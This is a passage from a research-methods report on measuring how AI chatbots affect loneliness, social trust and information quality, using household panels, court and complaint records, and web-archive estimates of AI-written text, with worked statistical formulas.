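$$C_{i,t+1} = c\, C_{it} + d L_{it} + v_{i,t+1}$$

The coefficient $b$ shows whether, among people who are equally lonely now, those who use chatbots more are lonelier at the next wave. The coefficient $d$ shows whether, among people who use chatbots equally now, the lonelier ones use them more later. If both are positive, loneliness and chatbot use may each be increasing the other.

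Loneliness that follows chatbot use may have another cause. Someone who expects to lose their job may turn to a chatbot months before the loss makes them lonely, and $b$ would then be positive even if the chatbot did no harm. The simple version of the model also mixes changes within people with lasting differences between them. Many researchers therefore add a random intercept, which requires at least three waves of data and separates each person's long-run average from temporary departures from it. They can then test whether people who use chatbots more than they usually do are later lonelier than they usually are.

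The time between waves also affects which changes a panel can detect. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied a random-intercept model to four waves of data from 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 and over, collected between 2011 and 2022. The waves were about three years apart, so an effect that built up in a few weeks and faded within six months would probably not show up in the data.

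### What the large panels ask

Four of the larger panels cover trust and loneliness as follows:

| Panel | Country | First wave | Social trust | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOEP | Germany | 1984 | Three statements, about every five years since 2003 | Three questions, in 2013, 2017 and 2021 |
| Understanding Society | United Kingdom | 2009 | One question, added in the 2022–24 wave | Four questions, in each recent wave |
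| LISS | Netherlands | 2007 | One 0–10 question, most years | Six-item scale, most years |
| HILDA | Australia | 2001 | One statement, in some waves | One statement, every year |

Germany's Socio-Economic Panel (SOEP), run by the German Institute for Economic Research, interviews households every year. Of the 23,991 households contacted between March and October 2025, 17,184 took part, which produced 22,239 interviews with adults (Link, Ruland and colleagues 2026, *SOEP-Core*). The last loneliness measurement before ChatGPT's release dates from 2021, during the pandemic. If the pandemic isolated young people most, and they also took up AI soonest, their recovery could be mistaken for a benefit of AI.

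SOEP's baseline from before ChatGPT is smaller than its overall size suggests. SOEP regularly adds new samples because households leave the study and immigrants arrive. Only 753 of the households contacted in 2025 belonged to the original 1984 samples. About 35% belonged to samples that started in 2023 or later, so SOEP has no pre-ChatGPT answers from them.

Understanding Society began with around 40,000 households, according to Verian (2023), one of the companies that carry out its interviews. Members take part once a year, though each wave of interviews is spread over about two years. Understanding Society's *Wave 14* lists a loneliness module and a new module on generalised trust, with one question based on a scale from the ONS and the OECD. That wave ran from 2022 to 2024, so the panel happens to have a trust baseline from before ChatGPT's release for some members but not for others.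 Understanding Society's list of new and rotating topics for Wave 15 includes loneliness but not trust, and neither wave's list includes a module on AI.

The Dutch LISS panel is better suited to quick additions. Centerdata has run its eight yearly core surveys since 2007, and researchers can link any new study to the same people's earlier answers (Centerdata, *LISS panel*). The core survey on politics and values reached its 18th wave in the winter of 2025–26 (Elshout, 2026, *Politics and Values > Wave 18*). In September 2025, panel members answered questions about using chatbots for health, in what is listed as a single-wave study (Krahmer, 2026, *AI chatbots for health related questions*). Researchers could compare those answers with many years of loneliness data, but without a second wave they can't see who started or stopped using chatbots this way.

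HILDA, which the Australian government funds, has completed 24 waves (Summerfield, Garrard and colleagues, 2025, *HILDA User Manual*). It has the most regular loneliness series of the four, although it relies on a single statement, which is a crude measure. Tuda (2026) used HILDA data in *The Impact of AI Exposure on Labor Market Outcomes and Worker Well-Being* and found that people exposed to AI became less satisfied with their job security but felt more autonomous. The data cover 2002 to 2022, when hardly anyone had used a modern chatbot, so "exposure" must mean something other than chatbot use.

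### When AI questions arrived

SOEP added an AI module to its main survey in 2025. It measures attitudes to AI in work, healthcare and education, using a nine-item scale from *An economical measure of attitudes towards artificial intelligence* (Gnambs, Stein and colleagues, 2025). More than 16,000 people answered it, according to SOEP's annual report. This will be a useful series on opinion, but attitudes don't show whether people use AI, since someone can approve of AI in hospitals without ever having used a chatbot.

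*The German Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)* (Gnambs, Griese and Zinn, 2026) notes that large socio-economic panels "have rarely addressed" people's use and evaluation of AI. Zinn directs one such panel, SOEP. The AIEAS asks whether people have heard of an AI application, whether they have experience with it, how they feel about it, and whether they intend to use it. Each item uses a short vignette to describe a particular application rather than asking about "AI" in general, which one respondent may take to mean ChatGPT and another a robot.

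Vignettes take time to read, and panels have little interview time. The AIEAS therefore uses planned missingness, giving each respondent only some of the items. Because the researchers decide which items to leave out, the gaps don't depend on what people would have answered, and a statistical model can combine the partial answers. Measurements of any one person are less precise as a result. Gnambs and colleagues interviewed 30 participants to check that they understood the items, then tested the instrument online with 1,084 participants and found that it measured what it should with satisfactory precision.

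The AIEAS covers work, healthcare and education, the same three areas as the earlier scale. It could identify people who use AI to prepare for an exam, but might miss those who talk to a companion chatbot every night. To study loneliness, a panel would need categories closer to those in *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*. That study followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and distinguished conversation and advice from uses such as programming and translation.

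Germany's National Educational Panel Study (NEPS), which follows more than 70,000 people from infancy to adulthood, shows how long it can take to add new questions to a panel. In December 2024, NEPS invited proposals for questions on people's motives for using AI, knowledge of it and trust in it (*AI in educational contexts*, 2024). In April 2026, LIfBi, the institute that runs NEPS, announced the choice of two modules of three questions each, on motives and on trust in AI (*Successful call for modules*, 2026). Adults will first answer them in May 2028 and again in 2032, and one cohort of students will answer them in autumn 2028. The first answers will arrive almost three and a half years after the call and five and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

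Members of that student cohort who move up a grade each year were in fifth grade when ChatGPT came out. By 2028 they will have spent most of their secondary schooling with ChatGPT available. Besides the new modules, NEPS has separate questions on how often people use AI for tasks such as writing, translating and programming. LIfBi's *AI in the context of education* (2025) still described those questions as planned in October 2025. The new modules don't cover social trust.

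Some panels added questions about AI sooner. Wagner, Donnay and Stier (2025), in *DigiVox*, describe a module for the GESIS Panel, another German survey, that includes the question "Have you ever used ChatGPT?" The five answers run from "Regularly" to "I don't know what ChatGPT is". The module mirrors one that a Swiss panel used in autumn 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's launch. It also covered products such as Google Bard, a name Google has since dropped, so a long series would need at least one question that doesn't depend on brand names.

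### The cost of starting late

If a panel adds its first questions about AI in 2028, it will still have its members' earlier answers about loneliness. Since almost nobody used chatbots before November 2022, researchers could compare the change in loneliness from 2021 to 2028 among users with the change among everyone else. But they couldn't compare users just before and just after adoption, because they wouldn't know when anyone adopted. Over seven years, people also marry, divorce, move and retire, which can change how lonely they are. Someone whose loneliness rose in 2024 may have started using a chatbot in 2023 or in 2026, and the chatbot could have caused the rise only if they started in 2023. People who tried AI and gave it up would count as non-users unless researchers also asked about past use. Researchers could ask members when they started, but many would misremember the date.

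The loss of statistical precision is smaller. Imagine a panel of 10,000 people with the American adoption rates from the Elon survey, where 52% were weekly users in early 2025 and 65% in May 2026. Assume that nobody stopped, that the design effect is 1.5, and that a person's loneliness scores at two waves correlate at 0.5. The spread of changes in loneliness then equals the ordinary SD, and the smallest detectable difference between adopters and non-users is

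$$2.8 \times \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1.5 \times \left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{adopters}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{non-users}}}\right)}$$

With exposure data from the beginning, the panel could detect a difference of 0.07 SD between 6,500 adopters and 3,500 non-users. If the questions began in early 2025, only the 1,300 newest users would have data from both before and after adoption, and the smallest detectable difference would rise to 0.11 SD. That is still quite sensitive, but people who waited until 2025 may respond to chatbots differently from those who were eager to try them in 2023.

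Studies designed around AI have the same gap. IWM Tübingen, a German research institute, has published data from an American sample surveyed six times, every two months, between September 2024 and July 2025. Surveys this frequent are far better than yearly ones for tracking short-term changes, but ChatGPT had already been available for nearly two years by the first wave.

### Two measures of loneliness, two results

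Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested over 12 months whether turning to AI for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts turning to AI. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, they surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times, four months apart. Of the 2,149 people who completed at least one survey, 979 completed all four and 466 completed three. In each survey, 26–30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, which could mean asking for advice on a life decision as well as seeking companionship.

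Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, and separately with a broader and more stable measure of social connection. People who felt more isolated or less connected used chatbots more at the next wave. Increased chatbot use also predicted more emotional isolation four months later, but did not significantly predict a loss of social connection.

Perhaps chatbots affect passing feelings of isolation without changing people's relationships much, at least within a year. Or the broader measure may have missed a real effect, since a score that hardly changes in four months leaves little change to explain. The result for isolation may also be spurious. A single question is a noisy measure, so adjusting for someone's earlier answer only partly adjusts for how isolated they really were. If isolated people are more likely to use chatbots, as both measures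 suggest, chatbot use is then a second sign of earlier isolation and can predict later isolation without causing it. And with two independent tests at the usual 5% standard, the chance of at least one false positive is about 10% if there is no real effect.

Folk and Dunn controlled for major life events such as breakups and relocations, which rules out some changes in circumstances as explanations, but they called their analyses exploratory and urged caution. The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier. A panel with room for only one of the two measures would have produced a clear answer about whether chatbots make people lonelier, but the answer would have depended on which measure it used.

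### A follow-up that lost most of its sample

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, romantic partners or therapists. They surveyed 1,182 American users between September 2024 and September 2025. About a year after their first survey, 439 of them (37%) answered a second one.

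Most of the people who didn't answer Zhang and colleagues' follow-up could no longer be reached. The study had recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and 59.5% of the original participants were no longer active there. More than 90% of the roughly 480 people still within reach answered. A household panel has its members' addresses, so it can look for those who move or stop replying.

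People who returned for the second survey still differed from those who didn't. All else equal, the odds of returning were about 37% lower for people whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive, and about 27% lower for people whose well-being was one standard deviation higher. The average response to "I am satisfied with my life" was 4.99 on a seven-point scale in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers all 1,182 people and the second covers only the 439 who returned, and they were less happy than the rest to begin with.

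To reduce this bias, Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction. They first estimated how likely each person was to return, given their answers to the first survey. For the well-being models, they then calculated

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\phi(z_i)}{\Phi(z_i)}$$

where $z_i$ is the person's predicted score for returning, $\Phi(z_i)$ is the corresponding probability under a normal distribution, and $\phi(z_i)$ is the height of the normal curve at that point. The value of $\lambda_i$ is large for people who returned against the odds. If such people tend to share some unmeasured trait, including $\lambda_i$ in the model can adjust for it.

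The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but doesn't directly affect their well-being. The obvious candidate here is the number of Prolific tasks a person had successfully completed, since an increase of one standard deviation roughly doubled the odds of returning. But people who spend many hours on paid surveys may also see less of their friends, in which case the correction could be wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction can't eliminate bias from factors they didn't observe.

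The main finding is that people who were more engaged with chatbots at follow-up had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. Engagement at the first survey predicted engagement a year later. The estimated effect of early engagement on later well-being through later engagement was small, at 0.02 to 0.03 SD per SD of engagement.

This is weaker evidence about causes than a full cross-lagged model would give. Later chatbot use and later well-being come from the same survey, and the equations for well-being don't include any effect of earlier well-being on later use. If a bad year led people to use Character.AI, the result could therefore look much the same. Zhang and colleagues also replaced use at follow-up with simulated use at points between the two surveys. The association stayed negative but weakened as the simulated point moved closer to the first survey, as one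 would expect if low well-being was causing some of the use. They suggest that chatbots displace human company, but they measured time with other people only at follow-up, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen.

The choice of measure mattered here too. In the first survey, participants picked one main purpose for using chatbots, and in the second they rated each purpose separately. The new format was better because many people had several purposes, but the change makes growth in companionship use hard to measure. Both surveys also asked people to describe their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords, which an AI model sorted into categories. People who had picked companionship as their main purpose used chatbots more intensively a year later (p = 0.003). When the researchers identified companionship from the keywords instead, they found no significant link (p = 0.465).

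By follow-up, 108 of the 439 participants had stopped using chatbots. Zhang and colleagues counted their use as zero, and got consistent results when they excluded these people. Participants had to have used Character.AI for more than a month to enrol, and half had used it for more than a year, so the study has no measure of their well-being from before they started. Experiments that assign chatbot use at random avoid this problem, though they usually run for much shorter periods.

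### How much panel members will put up with

Better evidence would require more from panel members: extra waves, new questions, and perhaps records of their chatbot use, which people often misjudge. *How panel members react to multiple requests for additional data over time* (2026) examined the effect of such requests in Understanding Society's Innovation Panel, which researchers use to try out new methods. Over the years, researchers had asked its members for hair and blood samples, time diaries, app use and permission to link official records. The more tasks people had been invited to do, the less likely they were to take part in later tasks and later annual interviews. The effect was small, but a panel can't easily replace someone with ten years of answers. Research on AI would suffer more if heavy users tired of the requests first, just as the heaviest Character.AI users were the least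 likely to return.

LISS has tried data donation, in which people share records of their own digital activity with researchers. In one project, members donated WhatsApp group chats. *Data donation in the LISS panel* (Mulder, 2026) concludes that the method is feasible but attracts fewer participants than surveys, mainly because it involves too many steps.

SOEP plans to rely more on adding people. Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's *Stellungnahme des Senats SOEP 2.0* (2025), an assessment by the association of German research institutes that includes SOEP's host, describes a proposal to expand the core sample from 15,000 to 25,000 households, so that each quarter's data represent the whole population. The project would cost about €3.3 million a year, including €2.6 million for the larger sample and incentives to take part, or about €260 per added household. Quarterly data could date a national change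 more closely than yearly data, but would show when an individual changed only if SOEP also interviewed the same people more often. The plan also includes flexible modules and "quick polls", which could ask about a new kind of AI much sooner than NEPS's procedure allows. The association's senate rated the proposal "very good" in December 2025, and a funding decision was due in 2026.

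## Administrative records: courts, complaints, health and voting

Courts, hospitals and complaint services record every case that reaches them, so their data don't have the dropout problem that household panels do. Their records often go back well before 2022 and cost far less than a new survey. But they count events rather than measure attitudes. To use lawsuits as a measure of social trust, a researcher has to argue that distrustful people sue more and that suing hasn't become easier, although AI has probably made it easier.

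Random variation matters less in complete records than in samples. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, count an average of 23,210 US federal civil cases a year with a self-represented party (someone without a lawyer) from 2005 to 2022. If such cases arrived independently at a constant rate, the yearly total would typically vary by about $\sqrt{23{,}210}$, or 152 cases, and the minimum detectable change between two years would be about 600 cases, or 2.6%. The real variation is larger because some events produce many cases at once. Shah and Levy had to exclude a 2020 mass filing that gave one Florida district 196,000 self-represented cases, more than 1,400 times its usual number.

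Several kinds of record might reflect trust, cohesion or loneliness:

| Record | Frequency | Usual lag | Access | Possible effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal lawsuits | Daily | About three months | Case data free, documents incomplete | More people sue without a lawyer |
| US consumer finance complaints | Daily | About two weeks | Free, with the text if the consumer agrees | More complaints, and longer ones |
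| Calls to the US crisis line | Monthly | Weeks to months | Totals only | Fewer calls if chatbots replace them, more if chatbots recommend them |
| Voter turnout | Every election | Weeks for totals, months for individual records | Totals free, individual records vary by state | Could go either way |
| Retractions of scientific papers | Daily | Often years after publication | Free database | More retractions of fabricated papers |

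### Lawsuits without lawyers

Lawsuits show the clearest break after 2022. For two decades, about 11% of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, had a self-represented party. The share was 11.4% in the 2023 fiscal year, but Shah and Levy found that it rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of these cases reached 41,490 in 2025, nearly twice the earlier average. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives 29,323 for 2026 as of May. If that count began with the fiscal year in October, the full-year total would reach 44,000 or more at the same rate.

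*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) measured the share of self-represented plaintiffs in each quarter. That share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 3 percentage points a year afterwards, with no significant jump at the release. Gradual adoption of AI would produce this pattern, but so would anything else that built up over the same years.

Easier drafting seems to explain the rise in self-represented cases better than growing poverty or distrust does. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while cases where only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. If people had stopped trusting lawyers, or could no longer afford them, more defendants should have gone without one too. Cohen-Sasson also found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers,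 which courts grant to people who can't afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

The increase also varies by type of case. Shah and Levy sorted 86 types by how often people represented themselves before AI. Self-representation rose sharply where it was already common, as in civil rights and foreclosure cases, and barely changed in areas such as patents and product liability, where a plaintiff needs experts and long preparation. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022. Neither paper claims to prove that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access at the same time. But a general fall in trust would not explain why the increase differs so much between types of case.

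### Why more complaints need not mean more distrust

Complaints raise the same difficulty. Suppose that $G$ people have a grievance and a share $p$ of them complain. The number of complaints is then

$$N = G \times p$$

If $p$ rises from 4% to 6%, complaints increase by half even though nobody has been treated worse. AI can raise $p$ by drafting the complaint, and $G$ by telling people about rights they didn't know they had. Distrust could raise $G$, because people who suspect every company may feel wronged more often, but it could also lower $p$, because people who also distrust the ombudsman may not bother to complain.

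Many complaint services have become much busier. According to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 3.2 million in 2024, and 88% of them concerned credit reporting. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) reports that complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman were more than 50% higher in the first half of 2026 than two years earlier. It lists a new law on renting, greater awareness of rights, and AI as causes. FSCL, a New Zealand scheme for financial disputes, investigated 49% more disputes in 2025/26 than the year before and cites both the economy and AI as causes. These totals can't show how much each cause contributed.

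Monthly data help only if they start early enough. In *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum used freedom-of-information requests to obtain three years of monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies. He found a broad increase, but the series begin too late to provide much of a baseline from before ChatGPT. The series also contain false signals, such as a dip and then a jump in the Pensions Ombudsman's figures for mid-2023, which occurred because its online form was out of service for a while.

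AI may also prevent complaints. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, describes a survey of 2,196 adults for the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales. In the past year, 22% had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service, and 54% of those had used AI to help. Among people who used AI to decide whether to complain, 47% said it influenced them not to and 32% said it influenced them to go ahead. These answers come from fewer than 300 people, who can't be sure what they would have done without AI. But anyone who decided not to complain because of AI would be missing from complaint records.

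A change in the rules can also outweigh any effect of AI. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British consumers and financial firms, received 47,300 complaints in the last quarter of 2025, down from 68,400 a year earlier. FStech's *Complaints to Financial Ombudsman fall to lowest level in two years* links the drop to new charges for professional representatives and a pause in handling car finance complaints. In a small sample, the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated that AI had contributed to up to 35% of replies to its initial assessments. A researcher who looked only at the totals might conclude that consumers had become more satisfied as AI came into heavy use.

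### AI in the text of the records

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated the share of AI-written text in 687,241 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Their method estimates the share across a whole body of text instead of judging each document separately. It wrongly attributed about 1.5% of the text from before ChatGPT's release to AI. The estimate rose to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% by August 2024. Estimates also reached about 24% for corporate press releases on one distribution service and 14% for United Nations press releases. Growth slowed in late 2023, either because most people willing to use AI had already started or because newer models' writing was harder to recognise.

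These percentages are rough. Shin, Kim and Shin (2023), in *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, applied a commercial detector to more than 1.1 million complaints from the same agency and classed 9.8% of those from March 2024 as probably written by AI. They counted only complaints that scored at least 99%, so their figure should be lower than one that includes lightly edited text. Both estimates predate the doubling of complaints in 2025, and neither shows what share of the additional complaints AI wrote.

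Shah and Levy ran a detector on 200 complaints from federal lawsuits for each year from 2019 to 2026, including some drafted by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Signs of AI use are more common in complaints about lawyers. Rose reports that the Legal Ombudsman's reviewers found them in 51% of files, but the reviewers counted features that people could also have produced before 2022, such as heavy use of bold text and the lack of a clear request.

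AI writing can distort what researchers measure from the text of complaints. If chatbots turned furious drafts into polite, formal ones, a researcher who tracked public anger by counting hostile words would wrongly conclude that it was falling. Length is also a poor measure of how strongly people feel. Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*, describes professional representatives who sent the Financial Ombudsman Service more than 200 pages in reply to a six-page provisional decision.

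Officials' reactions also change the number of submissions. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for more numerous or more complex submissions. These include public comments, freedom-of-information requests, lawsuits and complaints. In 14 cases, governments responded by making submission harder. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation. A later fall in submissions may therefore reflect these barriers rather than greater trust or less interest in politics.

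The collection can't show how common such surges are, because Schmitz and colleagues started with 2,288 candidate services and kept only cases in which somebody had publicly blamed AI. Officials can notice odd prose but may miss AI use in a short online form. Some of the series also began to rise before ChatGPT's release, so the officials who blamed AI may be only partly right.

### Outcomes and comparison groups

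Outcomes can help distinguish a rise in real grievances from a rise in complaints because AI makes them easier to write. As the total grows, the share that investigators uphold should fall if AI mainly encourages weak complaints, but hold steady or rise if companies are treating people worse. However, AI can also affect the outcome. Shin and colleagues found that companies granted some form of relief in 49.3% of probable AI complaints, compared with 39.9% of probable human ones. Their experiments suggest that better writing causes at least part of the gap. If AI writes a tenth of complaints and better writing causes the whole gap, the overall relief rate rises by about 0.9 percentage points even if the underlying grievances don't change.

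Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of finished cases whose complaints had the marks of AI writing and 53.6% of the others. People with weaker cases may be more likely to use AI, so this doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's chances. The gap would also be very hard to see in national figures, because complaints with these marks made up only about 18% of the finished cases in this comparison and raised the overall dismissal rate by just 1.3 points.

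Shah and Levy found little change overall, with dismissals making up about 60% of outcomes before AI and 63% afterwards. Among recently filed lawsuits, only the quickest have ended, and quick cases tend to end differently from slow ones. To make the comparison fair, Shah and Levy included only lawsuits filed at least 180 days before their data ended, and compared those that finished within 180 days.

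A finding is more useful if it depends on checking the facts than if it depends on how persuasive the complaint is. The Legal Ombudsman received 37% more complaints in 2025/26 than the year before, and found poor service in 72% of those it assessed. It accepted 41% more complaints about home purchases and sales and found poor service in 78% of the assessed cases, which suggests that much of the demand reflects real problems. Accepted complaints about immigration rose by 49%, while the rate of poor service fell by eight percentage points to 70%. The fall could mean that complaints were weaker, but it could easily be chance, because only about 56 immigration complaints seem to have been assessed, giving a standard error of about six points for a single year.

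Researchers can also compare the affected group with one for which AI makes less difference. Cohen-Sasson used complaints on standard court forms as the comparison group because forms leave less room for AI-written text. The share flagged as AI rose by 4.3 percentage points for forms and 13.9 for freely written complaints, so forms are only a partial control. Cases with lawyers aren't free of AI either. Shah and Levy found that the number of documents and other entries in a case's first 180 days rose by 38% in self-represented cases and 23% in cases with lawyers.

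Telephone complaints might be the best comparison group for an ombudsman. If telephone and written complaints both increased, easier writing couldn't be the whole explanation. The comparison would fail if people who used to phone began to write with AI instead, or if chatbots advised people to phone. Consumers who complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service without a paid representative don't pay the new charges, but they may not be a stable comparison group, because the charges may have led some people to drop their representative and complain directly. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, consumers or their friends and family brought about 82% of cases in 2025/26.

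### Health, voting and retractions

Mental-health records track loneliness more closely than lawsuits track trust, but chatbots can change how many people seek help as well as how many need it. Calls to crisis lines will fall if lonely people talk to a chatbot instead, even if loneliness doesn't fall, and will rise if chatbots tell distressed users to phone. American call counts are also harder to interpret because the national crisis line introduced the short number 988 in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. Calls rose afterwards because more people knew the number and could remember it. Hospital admissions for self-harm depend less on convenience, but they miss most lonely people, who never harm themselves.

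Voter turnout can be measured exactly, but it is only loosely related to cohesion, since people may vote in large numbers because they fear the other side. It also changes a great deal without AI, as when turnout in US presidential elections rose from about 60% of eligible voters in 2016 to 66% in 2020. Volunteering is more closely related to cohesion, but the main US figures come from a survey every two years. The share of Americans who volunteered through an organisation fell from 30% in 2019 to 23% in 2021, then recovered to 28% in 2023. The pandemic is the obvious explanation, and an effect of AI on volunteering would have to be large to stand out against such changes.

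Retractions could measure the reliability of published science, which is one part of information quality. Lai and colleagues suggest tracking them together with a survey of public trust in science, which would require a baseline for each. Retraction counts reached a misleading peak in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Publishers withdrew more than 10,000 papers that year, but about 8,000 came from one publisher, Hindawi, which was removing papers with compromised peer review, most of them published before ChatGPT came out. Researchers should therefore group retractions by the year in which the paper appeared and compare papers of the same age, as Shah and Levy did with lawsuits. If they count retractions within three years of publication, the first full results for papers from 2026 would arrive at the end of 2029.

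### What courts and hospitals can log

Lai and colleagues favour studying courts and hospitals over whole societies partly because these institutions can log the use of AI. A court could ask everyone involved in a case whether and how they used AI, then compare outcomes with those of earlier cases. A hospital could link its doctors' use of AI models to their patients' later outcomes. Such logs would be better evidence than guessing from prose style whether someone used AI, if people answered truthfully, but litigants who expected a judge to disapprove of AI might not.

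This works well for studying what happens inside the institution, such as whether AI notes lead to more medical errors, but less well for studying who goes there. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) reports that one in six people with a legal dispute in the past two years had used a chatbot to discuss it or to draft complaints. If a chatbot persuades someone to settle with a neighbour out of court, that person will never answer the court's question. Lai and colleagues note a similar gap in hospitals, where staff may not know that a patient used AI for self-diagnosis at home.

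The gap is wider for social cohesion because most contact with AI and most of its possible effects occur outside institutions. No public body records whether people spend their evenings with a chatbot or have stopped trusting strangers. A hospital could ask patients about both, but that would be a survey, and it would cover only people who are ill.

### Linking records to surveys

Researchers can partly solve this problem by linking survey answers to administrative records. The Nordic countries are the best places to do this because each resident's personal identity number appears in the health, tax, education and population registers. A researcher in Denmark could ask 20,000 people about chatbot use and loneliness, then add their medical prescriptions, hospital contacts and household changes going back to ten years before ChatGPT's release. The registers also include people who refused the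 survey or dropped out, so the researcher could compare them with those who answered.

Linkage is much harder without such a number. Cohen-Sasson matched 97% of the complaint texts to official case data, but this doesn't link them to other records about the people involved. Shah and Levy had only litigants' last names, so they couldn't reliably tell whether two lawsuits filed under the name Smith came from the same person.

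In the Nordic countries, the national statistical office typically matches the records, replaces identity numbers with codes, and keeps the data on its own servers. Approved researchers can analyse individual records there but can take out only summary results. European data-protection law permits research on health data with safeguards like these. A study that uses only registers can often go ahead without asking each person for consent, but survey participants generally have to know about the linkage or agree to it, depending on the country. Adding people's chatbot conversations would be much more sensitive and would need the AI companies' cooperation.

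The number of people whose AI use is known limits the precision of such a study. Suppose that 5% of people contact a mental-health service each year. In a country of five million, researchers with complete registers could detect a change of about 0.04 percentage points from one year to the next, if sampling variation were the only noise. If they instead compared 10,000 chatbot users with 10,000 non-users from a linked survey, the smallest difference they could detect would be about 0.9 points, which is more than a sixth of the usual rate. To detect a difference of 0.3 points, they would have to survey about 170,000 people.

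## Web and media data on the quality of information

No public body records what people read or whether it is true. Researchers of information quality rely instead on web archives, tests of chatbots, opinion surveys and traffic figures, which measure different things. Web archives can show how much content AI writes, and tests of chatbots can show how accurate some of the information reaching people is. Neither shows whether people's beliefs become more or less accurate. AI could write half of all web pages while hardly anyone read them, and a chatbot could give perfect answers that its users didn't believe. *New sources of inaccuracy* similarly distinguishes how AI produces errors from how people interpret and react to them.

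### How much of the web AI writes

Most estimates rely on detectors, programs that look for statistical patterns typical of language models. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) applied one to pages newly archived by the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025. They tested the longest paragraph of each English page and left out pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of new pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

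Two other studies estimate AI's share of all pages online, old and new. Both use Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of the web about once a month. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in 10% of English pages from July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covered all languages, corrected for detector errors, and estimated the share at 24% for August 2026.

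| | Pages | What the figure covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | 33 monthly samples, English | Pages new to the archive, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 490,000 from 49 snapshots, English | All pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The 10–15% of pages with a date | Pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million from 71 snapshots, all languages | All pages with at least 500 characters of main text, August 2026 | 24% |

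The two 35% figures agree less than they seem to, because one covers pages that were new in mid-2025 and the other covers all pages with a publication date between late 2022 and July 2026. Pew Research Center also notes in its methodology that pages with dates aren't a random subset of the web.

It's also unclear whether the spread of AI writing is slowing. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. But they also cite the marketing firm Graphite, which found the AI share of new English articles roughly flat from early 2025 to early 2026. If nobody revises old pages, the two shares are related as follows:

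$$\text{yearly growth in share of all pages} = \text{turnover} \times (\text{share of new pages} - \text{share of all pages})$$

Turnover is the fraction of pages that new ones replace each year. If the flagged share of new pages stayed flat, growth in the flagged share of the whole web should have slowed as it caught up. Perhaps AI kept spreading among pages that aren't articles, or site owners used it to rewrite old pages. The figures from Bestvater and colleagues support the acceleration. Among .com pages, the flagged share rose by 1.2 points between the first and second halves of 2025, then by 2.7 points in the following half-year.

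### Correcting for detector errors

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its specificity is the share of human-written texts that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share of a collection mixes correct flags with false ones:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true share} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true share})$$

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

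$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a detector with 95% specificity and 85% sensitivity flags 6% of pages. The true share is then

$$\frac{0.06 + 0.95 - 1}{0.85 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.01}{0.80} = 1.25\%$$

or about 1%. Out of 10,000 pages, AI wrote 125, and the detector catches 106 of them. It also flags 494 of the 9,875 human pages, so more than four-fifths of the flagged pages are false alarms.

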